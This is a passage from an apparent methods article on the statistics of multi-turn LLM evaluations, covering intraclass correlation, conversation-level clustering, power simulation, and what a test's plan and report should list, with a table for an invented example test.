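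The pilot data are not enough to determine which ICC is right, so the tester should run the simulation with several plausible values and choose a number of conversations that gives acceptable power for most of them. If the pilot showed signs of carry-over, the simulation should include it too, for example by raising the chance of failure on the turn after a failure.

### What the plan and the report should state

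A reader needs the same few facts to judge a test's plan beforehand and its result afterwards. The table lists them for a new test designed for ±1.5 points and for the original invented test, assuming that every conversation has its own scenario.

| | Plan for the new test | Report on the original test |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester scores | Each reply, as failed or acceptable | Each reply, as failed or acceptable |
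| Independent unit | Conversation | Conversation |
| Counts | 160 scenarios, 160 conversations, 4,000 turns | 40 scenarios, 40 conversations, 1,000 turns |
| Failure rate | 5% assumed | 50 failed turns (5.0%), in 14 conversations |
| ICC | 0.16 assumed, the upper end of the pilot's range | 0.105 estimated |
| Analysis | Standard error clustered by conversation, *t* distribution | The same, with a 95% interval of 2.4% to 7.6% |

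The plan has 160 conversations instead of 158 because the calculation uses the *t* distribution. The tester should also state in the plan how to count conversations that end early or crash, since a decision made after seeing the results could change the failure rate.

Miller recommends printing the number of clusters beside the number of questions, with the standard error in parentheses below each score. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* goes further and lists the ICC, the design effect, and the nominal and effective sample sizes for each scenario and condition. Its formula sets negative ICCs to zero, which can hide a negative correlation, so a report should mention this.

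The most useful addition is a file with one row per conversation, listing its scenario, number of turns and number of failures. The file for the invented test would have only 40 rows. Readers could use it to recalculate the ICC, cluster by scenario instead of by conversation, or treat the test as a pilot for their own. If the file also lists the turn numbers of the failures, readers can check whether the correlation weakens as turns get further apart.
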